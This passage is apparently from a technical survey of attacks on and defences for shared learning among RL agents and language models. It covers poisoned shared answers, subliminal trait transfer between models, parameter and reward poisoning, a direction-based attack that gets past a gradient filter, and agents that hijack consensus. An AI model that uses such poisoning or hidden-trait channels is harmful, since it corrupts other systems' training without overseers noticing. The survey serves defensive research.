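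Models can also share less text. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) compares three schemes: models pool whole answers, share only their rewards, or pass on a correct answer when the receiver has failed a question. Liu and colleagues found that the last scheme best balanced stable training with new information. They weren't studying attackers, and the order would probably be different for security, because a poisoned correct answer would arrive just when the receiver has no correct answer of its own to learn from.

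Sharing only rewards looks safest because the models exchange no text. Suppose a receiver has two right and two wrong answers, and a dishonest peer reports four rewards of 1. The right answers then get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, compared with +1 and −1 with the receiver's own rewards alone. The peer has distorted the size of the update, but right answers still score higher than wrong ones. However, sharing only rewards removes the main benefit of sharing, which is that the receiver sees solutions it couldn't find itself.

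Traits may also spread without being visible in the text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a model that is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes starts to favour cats too. A judge reading the numbers would find nothing to reject. Subliminal learning differs from decentralised GRPO in that the two models start from the same weights and the second only imitates the first, without rewards or answers of its own in the mixture. In the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues, the unwanted content is visible in the text, and the reward for a correct answer reinforces it. The title of the 2026 paper also attributes subliminal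 learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so the effect may depend on how the receiver trains.

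## Averaging network weights through a server

Agents can also share what they have learned by sending their network parameters. In federated reinforcement learning, a central server collects parameters, or proposed changes to them, and combines them into one policy for the whole group. The agents don't share their records. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that each have too few admission records to learn a good treatment policy but aren't allowed to share them.

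This only partly protects the records. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs an agent's states, actions and rewards from the changes it uploads.

### One round of training

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, divide each round into three steps:

1. The server sends the current policy parameters θ to all agents, or to a selection of them.
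2. Each agent acts with this policy for B episodes and computes how the parameters should change.
3. The server combines the proposed changes and updates θ.

A simple way to do step 2 is the policy gradient, which agent i computes as

g_i = (1/B) Σ R(τ) × Σ ∇ log π(a|s)

Here R(τ) is the total discounted reward of episode τ, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make action a more likely in state s. The higher an episode's reward, the more strongly the gradient favours the actions in it. With n agents and a learning rate η, the server then computes

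θ ← θ + η × (1/n) Σ g_i

In another common version, agents take many training steps between rounds and send their updated parameters, which the server averages. If every agent takes one step, the two versions give the same result, because the average of θ + ηg_i is θ plus η times the average gradient. Taking more local steps reduces communication but lets the agents' parameters diverge.

### Why the agents need a common starting point

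Averaging the weights of two networks that behave identically can produce a useless network. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

Suppose agent A's two units have incoming weights of 1 and −1, and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. For x = 3, the first unit contributes 3 and the second contributes 0. For x = −3, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes −3. The network therefore always returns x. Agent B has learned the same function with the two units swapped, so each of its four weights has the opposite sign to agent A's. Every averaged weight is 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input.

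When agents start from the same network and train briefly, their hidden units tend to keep the same roles, so an average of their weights can still work. This is one reason the server sends its parameters to the agents at the start of each round. An honest agent that started from its own random weights could damage the average as much as an attacker.

### Each advisee as its own server

Lei's federated advisory teacher-student framework (FATS) has no permanent server. An agent that requests advice acts as the server, its advisers send it their parameters, and it takes a plain average of them. All agents start from shared initial parameters.

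In the cooperative version, the agents share the network that chooses their actions. In the egocentric version, each agent keeps that network private and shares only a second one, which estimates how good an action is. Each agent trains its private network to choose actions that the shared network rates highly, so false parameters in the shared network can still affect its choices indirectly.

Lei compared six FATS agents with two methods that weight advice by how often the adviser has visited a state. The FATS agents needed 24% and 33% fewer steps than those methods in the cleaning task, and 32% and 79% fewer in routing. But the FATS agents used neural networks, while the comparison agents used ordinary Q-learning with a different learning rate, and Lei didn't run FATS agents without sharing. Readers therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from averaging weights.

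Lei also didn't test FATS with a dishonest adviser. Under plain averaging, such an adviser has full control of the average if it knows the sum of the other messages, as in the five-agent example. FATS also lets it send different parameters to each advisee, whereas an ordinary server would send everyone the same average. But an advisee can use a more robust rule and compare what it receives with its own parameters.

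### Two routes into the average

In data poisoning, an attacker that controls an agent corrupts its local training and lets it send the resulting parameters unchanged, while in model poisoning the attacker makes up the parameters. Data poisoning involves a corrupted environment, but it is included here because that environment is the attacker's own and the harm reaches other agents only through the parameters.

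Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could realistically manipulate an agent's environment or rewards. Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an attacker could buy a device that takes part in the system and feed false signals to its sensors. Fang and colleagues consider such manipulation impractical and leave it out. The answer probably depends on the device. Sending made-up parameters is easier and more flexible if the owner can rewrite the software, but if the software is locked, feeding the sensors false signals may be the only option.

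Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020), in *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge*, showed that one faulty agent can keep a whole group from learning. Sixteen agents played the Atari game Pong and updated one shared network. When one agent always made the opposite move to the one the policy chose, the group didn't learn to play. The agents pooled their experience instead of averaging separately trained weights, but the faulty agent affected the common policy in a similar way.

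Zhao and colleagues then made the fault occur only some of the time. Their percentages refer to one agent's actions, so dividing them by 16 gives the share of the group's actions. In Pong, training failed when 20% of one agent's actions were wrong, which is only 1.25% of all actions. Training was slightly unstable at 10% and normal at 5%. In Breakout, 10% prevented learning, and 2.5% gave acceptable results. The total number of wrong actions mattered more than how many agents made them.

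These thresholds are surprisingly low, because if one agent in sixteen exactly reversed its contribution, the combined update would shrink by only an eighth. The faulty agents made wrong moves "unknowingly", so they presumably recorded the move they intended with the result of the opposite move, which may do more harm than a simple reversal. The paper mentions no repeated runs, and its conclusion summarises a robot-arm experiment that the rest of the paper doesn't include. The result is a useful warning, but the exact thresholds need replication.

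### Poisoning the attacker's own rewards

Ma and colleagues studied deliberate data poisoning. Their attacker changes the rewards its agent receives in the direction that lowers the agent's training objective fastest. A budget limits the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If the standard budget of 1 is spread evenly over 300 steps, each reward changes by about 0.06. For comparison, an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart in the Cart Pole task earns 1 for every step the pole stays up.

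Many agents also train a critic, a network that estimates the value of states, and the server averages the critics too. The attacker therefore trains a public critic on the false rewards to send to the server, and a private critic on the true rewards to work out which changes do the most harm. This worked better than using one critic for both purposes.

In the experiments, agents took 50 local steps per round for 200 rounds, and the server took a plain average. With a budget of 1, one attacker could poison groups of at most three or four agents, depending on the task. When agents trained without critics, the damage was clear in Cart Pole and smaller in Inverted Pendulum, a similar task. The damage was greater when they used PPO, a popular method that includes a critic. Random changes to the rewards did much less harm.

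The proportion of attackers seems to matter more than the size of the group. In Cart Pole, the same proportion succeeded in groups of 4 to 100 agents. With a budget of 100, a single attacker could poison a group of 100, but that budget allows changes of almost 6 per reward, which a simple range check would detect. Ma and colleagues also proved that their attack lowers the group's objective, but the proof covers only one round with a single local step and a small enough budget, and it assumes a condition on the gradients that doesn't always hold.

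One proposed defence is for the server to test each policy for ten episodes and weight it by its average reward. This helped in groups of two agents, but performance stayed below that of clean training, and the defence worked poorly in Half Cheetah, a harder running task. The formula is also flawed because it divides each policy's reward by the sum of all the rewards, so rewards of 200 and −100 give weights of 2 and −1. The server would then double the first policy's parameters and subtract the second's from them.

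### Why reinforcement learning is harder to protect

Defences from federated supervised learning, where agents train on fixed sets of labelled examples, work poorly in reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues point out that policy gradients vary a great deal from one batch of episodes to the next. The same policy may balance a pole for 30 steps in one episode and 300 in another. Honest gradients therefore differ widely, which makes an attacker harder to detect, just as honest disagreement between Q-values does.

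In reinforcement learning, the data also depend on the policy. If an attacker spoils one round of training, the honest agents gather their next experience with the spoiled policy, whereas in supervised training they would still have the same labelled images. If that policy drops the pole after ten steps, the agents collect no data about step 50, so their gradients contain no information about it.

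Honest agents may also learn in different environments. Agents at two hospitals with different patients should propose different changes to the weights, and a filter can mistake that difference for an attack. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all agents learn in copies of the same environment, and leave differing environments to future work.

### Filtering gradients with a guarantee

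FedPG-BR (federated policy gradient with Byzantine resilience) assumes that an honest gradient from one episode is always within a known distance σ of the true gradient, so any two honest gradients are at most 2σ apart. The server finds the gradients that are within 2σ of more than half of those it received, and picks the one nearest to the mean of this group as a reference. It then drops every gradient more than 2σ from the reference and averages the rest.

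In the earlier example, the five messages were 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −9. With σ = 0.2, the server keeps the four honest messages, which are all within 0.4 of one another, and drops −9. The largest value the server would keep from the attacker is 1.4, which would move the average from 1.0 to 1.08.

Averages over B episodes scatter less, so the server first tries a tighter limit:

2σ √(V/B), with V = 2 ln(2n/δ)

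Here δ is the probability that some honest gradients fall outside it. If too few messages pass, the server goes back to 2σ. A false gradient that passes the filter is at most 3σ from the true one.

After filtering, the server runs a few episodes itself and uses them to refine the update. It therefore needs its own copy of the environment, which may be hard to provide when the environment consists of hospital patients. Because the policy has changed slightly by then, the server gives these episodes importance weights, as SEAC does.

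The convergence theorem covers any malicious fraction α below one half. After T rounds, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most

C / (T B^(1/3)) + 8σ² / [(1 − α)² n B] + 96 α² σ² V / [(1 − α)² B]

where C depends on the task and the starting policy. The last term is the price of the attack. More agents don't reduce it, but more episodes per agent do.

Fan and colleagues translate this into the number of episodes each agent needs to reach a given accuracy, which scales as n^(−2/3) + α^(4/3), ignoring constant factors. For ten agents with three attackers, the two terms are 0.22 and 0.20, so the attackers nearly double the episodes needed. The total of 0.42 is still less than half the figure for an agent learning alone, which is 1. With 100 agents and the same share of attackers, the first term falls to 0.05 but the second stays at 0.20.

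In the experiments, three of ten agents sent random numbers, acted at random, or sent their gradients multiplied by −2.5. In Half Cheetah, two federated methods without a filter did worse than a single agent, and didn't learn at all when the three agents acted at random. FedPG-BR performed about as well as it did with ten honest agents. Three attackers that knew the filter and tried to send gradients 3σ off target reduced its performance only slightly.

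The guarantee is limited because a short gradient only means that small changes to the policy no longer help much, which can be true of a poor policy as well as a good one. It also requires an honest server. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) first gives a server-based filter that needs weaker assumptions, then removes the server.

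### An attack on the direction of learning

Earlier attacks tried to move the combined update as far as possible. Fang and colleagues argue that its direction matters more. Suppose the honest update is (1, 0). An attack that changes it to (0.2, 0) moves it by 0.8 but only slows learning down. An attack that changes it to (0.7, 0.7) moves it by slightly less, 0.76, but turns it by 45 degrees. Their Normalized attack therefore scales both updates to length 1 before it measures the difference:

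maximise ‖ u/‖u‖ − u′/‖u′‖ ‖

where u is the server's combined update without the attack and u′ is the update with it.

The attacker searches for a solution in two stages, because rules such as FedPG-BR's filter make abrupt choices that prevent it from solving the problem directly. It first looks for the most harmful direction by taking the honest combined update, scaled to length 1, and adding different amounts of a perturbation that points against the average gradient in every coordinate. It then tries different lengths in the same way. Each trial requires calculating what the server would do, so the attacker has to know the aggregation rule. In the main tests it also knew every agent's gradient.

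With nine attackers among 30 agents, this attack was the only one of five that did substantial damage to FedPG-BR in all three tasks. In Cart Pole, the reward fell from the maximum of 500 to 101.4, or to 242.6 when the attackers knew only their own nine gradients. The attack also worked when it started halfway through training.

This doesn't refute the theorem of Fan and colleagues, because the theorem requires δ to be at most 1 / (5nB), which is about 0.0004 for 30 agents and the 16 episodes per round used in Cart Pole, and Fang and colleagues set δ to 0.6. Even when all the conditions hold, an attacker may steer training towards a poor policy where the gradient is small. But the experiments do show that Fan and colleagues' own tests, which used simpler attacks, made the filter look safer than it is.

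### Voting among separately trained policies

Fang and colleagues' defence trains several policies instead of one. It sorts the agents into K groups by applying a hash, a fixed scrambling formula, to their identifiers, and each group trains its own policy with a robust rule such as the median. When an agent acts, it runs all K policies on the current state and combines their outputs, by majority vote if the actions are discrete or by geometric median if they are continuous, such as a force. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all K actions.

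The table shows three examples, each with 30% attackers and five groups.

| Task | Rule and attack | Reward without attack | Attacked, one policy | Attacked, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | FedPG-BR, Normalized | 500 | 101.4 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | Median, Normalized | 219.3 | −33.3 | close to the score without attack |
| Inverted Pendulum | Trimmed mean, random actions | 1,000 | 152.7 | 1,000 |

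The defence withstood all the attacks tested, as long as the groups used a robust rule. It failed when the groups used plain averaging, which makes sense because one attacker can then ruin a group's policy. In the task with continuous actions, replacing the geometric median with a mean or trimmed mean also made it vulnerable.

The theorem for discrete actions assumes the worst case, in which a single attacker controls its group's vote. Attackers can't change the decision in a given state if their number is at most half the winning action's lead over the runner-up, rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, one vote is subtracted from the lead first.) With five groups, the lead is at most five, so the guarantee covers at most two attackers, fewer than the nine in the experiments.

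The theorem for continuous actions has a similar limit. It requires fewer than K/2 attackers, f, and then bounds how far the chosen action can move by

2w (K − f) / (K − 2f)

where w is the largest distance between any group's proposal and the original decision. With five groups and two attackers, the bound is 6w. If the proposals originally differed from the decision by up to 0.5, the action could move by 3, which is half the range of forces in Inverted Pendulum.

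The defence would need at least 19 groups to withstand nine attackers. With 30 agents, most groups would then have one or two members, so the agents would lose nearly all the benefit of training together.

So the good results depend mainly on the robust rules within the groups, which the theorems leave out. Splitting 30 agents at random into five groups of six gives the nine attackers half or more of at least three groups in less than 1% of cases. Usually most groups keep an honest majority, and the vote corrects the others. With 12 attackers, the chance rises to 34%. Fang and colleagues report that their defence also held with 40% attackers in Cart Pole, but that may have depended on how the identifiers happened to divide the agents.

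If the hash formula is public and attackers can choose their identifiers, nine attackers can place three of themselves in each of three groups instead of leaving their placement to chance. A secret key in the formula would prevent this.

It's also unclear from the rewards whether smaller groups learn more slowly, because the scores in Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum reached their maximum. Fang and colleagues tested agents with different rewards, but they varied the rewards only by adding random noise, which averages out over time, unlike the differences between two hospitals.

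### More data behind each message

*When to Intervene?* (2026) studies an attacker that manipulates federated training only in states it picks, instead of all the time. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers, among others, malicious agents that resend scaled versions of their old gradients.

As a defense, *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) reduces the disagreement among honest agents, which attackers use as cover. The agents learn a Q-table, and the server sends them a copy that stays fixed for a whole training period. Each agent records many steps and averages the learning targets for each state-action pair. The server combines these averages with a trimmed mean and then updates the table once.

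Suppose single targets for some action have a standard deviation of 10. If each agent sends the average of 100 targets, these averages have a standard deviation of only 1, so a false value has to be ten times closer to the truth to be mistaken for an honest one. Chen and colleagues' confidence intervals narrow in the same way as agents gather more records.

With m steps per agent, Maity and Mitra's bound on the error grows in proportion to

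1 / √(λnm) + α / √(λm)

apart from logarithmic factors and terms in the discount factor. λ is the share of steps that an agent spends on the pair it visits least. Both parts shrink to zero with more data, so attackers can't cause a permanent error. Maity and Mitra also proved that no method can avoid an error proportional to α/√m.

The formula also suggests when recruiting more agents stops helping much. Its two parts are equal when n = 1/α², which is 100 agents if 10% are malicious and 10,000 if 1% are. Beyond that point, the attackers cause most of the error, and extra agents reduce only the smaller part.

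In a test with 2,000 agents, two attackers were enough to make a plain average unusable. The robust method kept the error at around 0.01 with 20 attackers. Five attackers that shifted their values by one standard deviation, an attack much like Lei's, did no more damage than five that sent −1,000,000.

With the test's 5,000 pairs of state and action, 100,000 steps per agent and a 5% chance of failure, the guarantee requires at least 52 agents. It therefore doesn't cover groups of four to ten like Lei's. It also doesn't cover neural networks.

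A second version lets agents see different parts of the environment. For each state, the server combines only the messages of agents that can visit it, and attackers must be a minority of those agents. If only three agents enter a room and two are malicious, this condition fails even if attackers are a minority of the whole group. All agents must still share the same rewards and rules, so this version handles hospitals that see different kinds of patients but not hospitals where the same treatment has different effects.

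Maity and Mitra's proof for realistic data is hard to use in practice. It requires agents to keep only widely spaced steps, because consecutive steps resemble each other. In their test, agents that kept every 140th step, or 60 of 8,400 each, had an error of 4.98. Agents that used every step had an error of 0.02.

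## Averaging network weights between neighbours

Agents without a trusted server can still average weights by exchanging them directly with their neighbours in a communication network. The best-studied method of this kind is consensus-based actor-critic learning, in which agents share the weights of their value estimates but keep their rewards and policies private. One agent can take control of such a group simply by not averaging its neighbours' weights into its own.

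### A team average from private rewards

Suppose five robots each receive their own reward and must find the behaviour that gives the group the highest average reward. Each robot sees the state and everyone's actions but only its own reward, so none of them can compute the average.

Each robot therefore trains a critic and a reward model as well as its actor. The critic V(s; v), with weights v, estimates the group's total future reward from state s. The reward model r̄(s, a; λ), with weights λ, estimates the group's average reward for a single step.

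After each step, agent i first corrects its critic with its own reward:

ṽ_i = v_i + α [ r_i + γ V(s′; v_i) − V(s; v_i) ] ∇V(s; v_i)

Here α is the step size, and ∇V is the direction in which the weights have to move to raise the estimate for s. The agent then sends ṽ_i to its neighbours and takes the consensus update:

v_i ← Σ c_ij ṽ_j

The sum runs over the agent and its neighbours, and the factors c_ij add up to 1. The agent updates λ in the same way, using the error r_i − r̄(s, a; λ_i).

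The first update fits an agent's weights to its own reward, and the second averages them with its neighbours' weights. If the averaging gives every agent the same overall influence, all agents' weights converge to the values they would reach if every agent had learned from the average reward. Each agent then improves its policy with the advantage r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s), which is SEAC's advantage with the agent's own reward replaced by the modelled group reward r̄.

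### One agent that refuses to average

Suppose two honest agents start at 0, a third always holds 10, and at each update the honest agents move to the average of all three values. They move to 3.33, then 5.56, then 7.04, closing a third of the remaining gap each time, so they approach 10. Adding honest agents only delays this. If 100 honest agents and one that never changes its value are all linked to one another, the honest agents cover half the distance in about 70 updates.

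Wang, Mou and Sundaram (2022) point out in *Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints* that encryption and identity checks are not enough against a misbehaving member. These measures can confirm that the third agent sent 10, but not that 10 is a fair value.

The honest agents' own rewards slow the attacker but do not stop it. If those rewards pull the honest values back towards 0 by a fraction α before each average, the values settle at 10 / (1 + 2α), which is 8.33 for α = 0.1 and 9.80 for α = 0.01. The algorithm shrinks α towards zero so that the weights can settle despite random rewards, and the honest values therefore converge to the attacker's value of 10.

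*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proves the corresponding result for the full learning method. The attacker trains its critic and reward model on its own rewards, sends the weights to its neighbours and skips the consensus update. Every other agent's critic and reward model then converge to the attacker's. Because the agents use these estimates to improve their policies, the whole group ends up pursuing the attacker's objective. The attacker can also invent its rewards, so it can choose almost any objective. The proof assumes a single attacker and estimates that are linear in their weights.

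This attack would be hard to detect from the messages, because the attacker sends weights produced by ordinary learning, which could equally have come from an honest agent with unusual rewards.

In the simulations, five agents on a 6-by-6 grid each had to reach their own target square without colliding. The agents used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their targets when nobody attacked. When one agent attacked by not averaging its weights with its neighbours', only that agent reached its target. Its reward depended on its own position and collisions, so the other agents learned almost nothing about where they should go.

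### Discarding the most extreme neighbours

The usual defence is a form of trimming called W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced). Each agent discards up to F values above its own and up to F below, where F is the number of attackers the defence is meant to tolerate, then averages the remaining values with its own. With F = 1, the two honest agents in the example discard the 10 and stay at 0.

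The filter works less well if the honest agents disagree. Suppose they hold 0 and 2. The agent at 0 discards the 10, averages its value with the 2 and moves to 1. The agent at 2 discards the 10 as too high and the 0 as too low, so it stays at 2. The first agent keeps moving towards 2, and the two end up agreeing on 2 instead of their average of 1. The 10 never enters an average, but it shifts the result by changing which value the first agent discards.

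The attacker can also prevent agreement by sending 10 to the agent at 2 and −10 to the agent at 0. Both honest agents then discard everything they receive and never move.

### How well connected the network has to be

The filter can fail this way because each honest agent has only one honest neighbour. Researchers use a property called r-robustness to describe the connections a network needs for the filter to work. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group.

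Most guarantees for these filters require (2F + 1)-robustness. An agent discards at most 2F values, so an agent with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group keeps at least one outside value. Two honest groups therefore can't keep discarding all of each other's values indefinitely. Even a fully connected network needs at least 4F + 1 agents to meet this condition, or five agents for one attacker and nine for two.

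*A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph* (2022) notes that ordinary connectivity is not enough. Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. Splitting this network would require removing ten agents. But if one group holds 0, the other holds 10, and F = 1, each agent discards the only value it receives from the other group, so the groups never agree, even without an attacker.

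Checking r-robustness directly means examining every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents. Ten agents form 28,501 such pairs, and 30 agents form about 100 trillion. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) proves that the problem is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so no known method is fast for every large network. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) turns the check into a standard optimisation problem that has good solvers. The 2022 paper uses sampling to separate networks well above the required level from those below it.

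The difficulty of checking robustness matters less to someone designing a fixed network, who can choose a layout whose robustness is already known. It is a bigger obstacle for moving robots, whose links keep changing.

### Why trimming each weight separately can fail

Trimming a critic's weights one at a time can produce a combination that no honest agent would accept. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and −3, −2 and −1 in another. Their task is to learn the average for each state, 2 and −2. One weight in their model is the estimate for the first state, and the other is the amount added to it to get the estimate for the second, so the correct weights are 2 and −4.

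An attacker always sends 5 for the first weight and −10 for the second. The honest agents trim both numbers every time, but they also trim the lowest honest value of the first weight and the highest honest value of the second, so the remaining averages are too high for the first and too low for the second. If both states are equally common, the weights settle at about 3.5 and −6. The estimate for the first state is 3.5, although no honest agent ever receives more than 3 there. In the simulation by Figura and colleagues, the estimate exceeded the highest honest reward in the same way.

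A stricter filter treats each list of weights as a single point in space and accepts only combinations of honest points, which requires many neighbours. For n weights and κ malicious neighbours, the method of Wang and colleagues needs at least (n + 1)κ + 2 messages, including the agent's own. With 40 weights and one malicious neighbour, that is 43 messages.

The defence that Figura and colleagues propose reduces each message to one number. In a linear model, every honest agent moves its weights along the same known direction, the feature vector φ, which describes the current state. Only the size of the move differs, because it depends on the agent's error. The receiver can therefore estimate agent j's error from its message:

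ε_ij = φ · (ṽ_j − v_i) / (α ‖φ‖²)

The method applies the W-MSR filter to these errors, averages those that remain to get ε_i, and takes the step v_i ← v_i + α ε_i φ. An attacker can still send any weights, but they affect the receiver only through the single number ε_i. In the two-state example, the estimates no longer overshot the honest rewards.

When the agents use neural networks, they can apply this projection only to the last layer. They use the ordinary trimmed mean for the hidden layers, so most of the network has only the weaker protection.

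Figura and colleagues tested the neural-network version with five agents on a 6-by-6 grid, averaging the results over five runs. One agent attacked by not averaging, by sending constant weights, or by training the shared weights on the negative of the honest agents' average reward. Without trimming, the honest agents did badly under all three attacks. When they trimmed one value from each end, they learned near-optimal policies, and trimming barely reduced performance when no agent attacked.

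The theorem for the linear version guarantees less than these results suggest. It requires a (2F + 1)-robust network and attackers whose behaviour eventually settles. Even then, the honest policies only come close to a local optimum of the honest agents' average reward. The remaining error grows with the differences between these agents' rewards and disappears if they all receive the same reward. But agents with identical rewards have little need to exchange weights here, since each already receives the group's average reward.

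### Why the honest average is out of reach

Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* that no better filter could remove this error in every case. They asked whether honest agents can learn the value of a fixed policy, measured by the average of the honest agents' rewards alone.

With four agents and at most one attacker, the argument goes as follows:

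1. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4.
2. In one case, agent 1 is the attacker, so the honest average is 3. In another, agent 4 is the attacker, so the honest average is 2.
3. In both cases, the attacker follows the algorithm perfectly.
4. Agents 2 and 3 see exactly the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same result, which is wrong in at least one of them.

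The attacker in this proof does nothing that looks malicious. In practice, an attacker could invent a reward and act consistently as if it were real, and no one could tell the attacker from an honest agent with different goals. The result holds even if every agent is linked to every other agent.

Hairi and colleagues then weakened the goal by allowing the group to give honest agents unequal weights. They proved that, even then, no algorithm can guarantee that more than h − f of the h honest agents receive any weight, where f is the number of attackers to tolerate. Suppose agents 1 to 4 have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4. If agent 4 is the attacker, the result has to lie between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is the attacker, it has to lie between 2 and 4. The middle agents can't tell which case they are in, so they have to choose 2, the only value in both ranges. In the first case, this gives agent 1 no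 weight even though it is honest.

A group of ten agents with two attackers may have to ignore two of the eight honest agents to be safe, which is a drawback when the members have different needs.

The same paper compares a trimmed mean with other aggregation rules in a navigation task with 40 features and ten agents, two of them malicious. The trimmed mean did best overall. Even under an attack designed against it, its error was close to that of plain averaging without an attack. However, the proof for this method covers only a single weight, and it shows that the honest agents come to agree on a value without showing that the value is good.

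In the tests, agents using Krum agreed closely under all three attacks, but their value estimates were poor. Clipping the neighbours' weights around the agent's own, a form of centred clipping, was also vulnerable.

### Comparing copies from different routes

Filtering also causes a second error when one agent influences another but not the reverse, as with the agents at 0 and 2. Agents can avoid this if they are sure that the others are honest. Lee and Panagou (2026) remove the imbalance in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which extends their earlier Q-learning method to the weights of critics and reward models.

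As before, neighbours relay what they receive, and an agent uses a message only if enough copies match. The agent receives one copy directly if it is linked to the sender, and one through each neighbour they share. The attacker can alter or block up to F transmissions per step, including relayed copies.

With F = 1, the receiver needs two matching copies, and the network must meet two conditions:

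- Any two agents have either at least three short routes between them or none. A short route is a direct link or a path through one shared neighbour.
- The pairs with at least three routes connect the whole group.

If two agents have three routes between them, the attacker can spoil one copy of the weights, but two correct copies still arrive. If they have no routes, the attacker can forge one copy, which isn't enough for the weights to be accepted. Exactly two routes would cause trouble, because the attacker could spoil a copy in one direction only. One agent would then reject the other's weights, while the other would still accept the first agent's weights.

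For larger F, the agents need r − F matching copies and either at least r routes or at most r − 2F − 1, where r is at least 2F + 1. Checking this condition takes one matrix multiplication and a search through the network, which is roughly n³ steps for n agents. For 30 agents, that is about 27,000 steps, whereas a direct check of r-robustness involves 100 trillion pairs.

Lee and Panagou also give a simple layout that always works: r hubs that are linked to everyone. For ten agents, the smallest version of this layout requires:

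| Corrupted transmissions tolerated per step | Hubs | Matching copies needed | Links, out of 45 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 35 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 45 |

Lee and Panagou had already noted in their work on Q-learning that relaying can make traffic grow with the square of the number of neighbours. A hub with nine neighbours sends its own weights nine times and then relays up to 81 copies. This is manageable when each copy is a single Q-value, but much harder when it is a large neural network.

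In return, the attack does no lasting harm to agents that use linear models. Lee and Panagou proved that the agents' critics and reward models converge to exactly the values they would reach without an attack. The policies settle at the kind of local optimum the method finds without an attacker, apart from the errors that linear models cause anyway.

In the test, ten simulated robots had to form a circle around a landmark. Their small neural networks trained for 10,000 episodes, with five random seeds. The attacker added an offset to the weights on one or two links of the same robot, and the layout of the communication network changed every 20 episodes. Robots using the new method earned as much reward as robots that were not attacked. Robots using the trimmed mean or the projection method of Figura and colleagues earned visibly less, even though the communication network was robust enough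 for the projection method's guarantee to apply.

### Honest agents, unreliable links

Like the Q-learning version, this method assumes that every agent is honest. The stubborn agent from the first example would easily defeat it, because matching copies would show only that the agent sent 10.

The method also can't protect against an attacker who controls everything that one honest agent sends, for example by hijacking its radio. Any network that meets the condition gives each agent at least 2F + 1 links, so such an attacker corrupts more than F transmissions at once. The guarantee is therefore better suited to scattered interference.

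Digital signatures would defend against altered messages with less traffic. If every agent signed its weights, a receiver could reject any altered copy, and one intact copy would be enough. Extra routes would still help if the attacker blocked messages, because signing a message doesn't ensure that it arrives. Lee and Panagou don't compare their method with signatures, so it is unclear when the extra traffic is worth it.

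Lee and Panagou chose this weaker attacker because Hairi and colleagues showed that an exact answer is impossible in general when members themselves may be dishonest. Methods that allow for dishonest members have to accept some error and try to limit its consequences.

### A safe policy as a backstop

*Secure Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Service Systems with Affinity and Byzantine Nodes* (2026), by Jiang, Pan and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, applies that approach to networks of servers that learn how to route or process jobs. A server may handle some jobs faster than others, for example because it has stored data from similar requests. Queues have no upper limit, so a malicious server that corrupts the others' weights can make waiting times grow without limit as well as spoil the learning.

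The researchers combine two defences, according to an account of the work by Shanghai Jiao Tong University Global College. The first is the W-MSR filter. The second mixes each server's learned policy with a fixed safe policy, such as sending every job to the shortest queue. The mix shifts towards the safe policy as the system becomes riskier, for instance when queues grow. If a server can measure the queues itself, false weights from its neighbours can't corrupt this part of its behaviour.

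Jiang and colleagues proved that the honest servers' policies converge to within a bounded distance of a stationary solution, where small changes no longer help, and that the queues remain stable under mild conditions. The result is inexact, like the other guarantees against malicious members, but it covers queues of any length, whereas earlier proofs assumed a limited set of states.

The tests covered requests to large language models, cloud computing and factory logistics, with 20% of the servers malicious. With no protection, queues grew almost without limit. With both defences, service times were slightly longer than normal. The safe policy probably explains part of this, since sending jobs to the shortest queue works reasonably well without any learning. Other tasks may not have a simple fallback like this. A robot that doesn't yet know how to reach its target could stay safe by not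 moving, but then it would never get there.

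## One network for every agent, and hidden triggers in shared weights

Agents that average their weights each keep their own network, so they can compare an incoming message with what they have learned themselves. Under full parameter sharing, a trainer updates a single network on the whole group's experience, and every agent chooses its actions by feeding its own observations into that network.

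### Why one network can serve many agents

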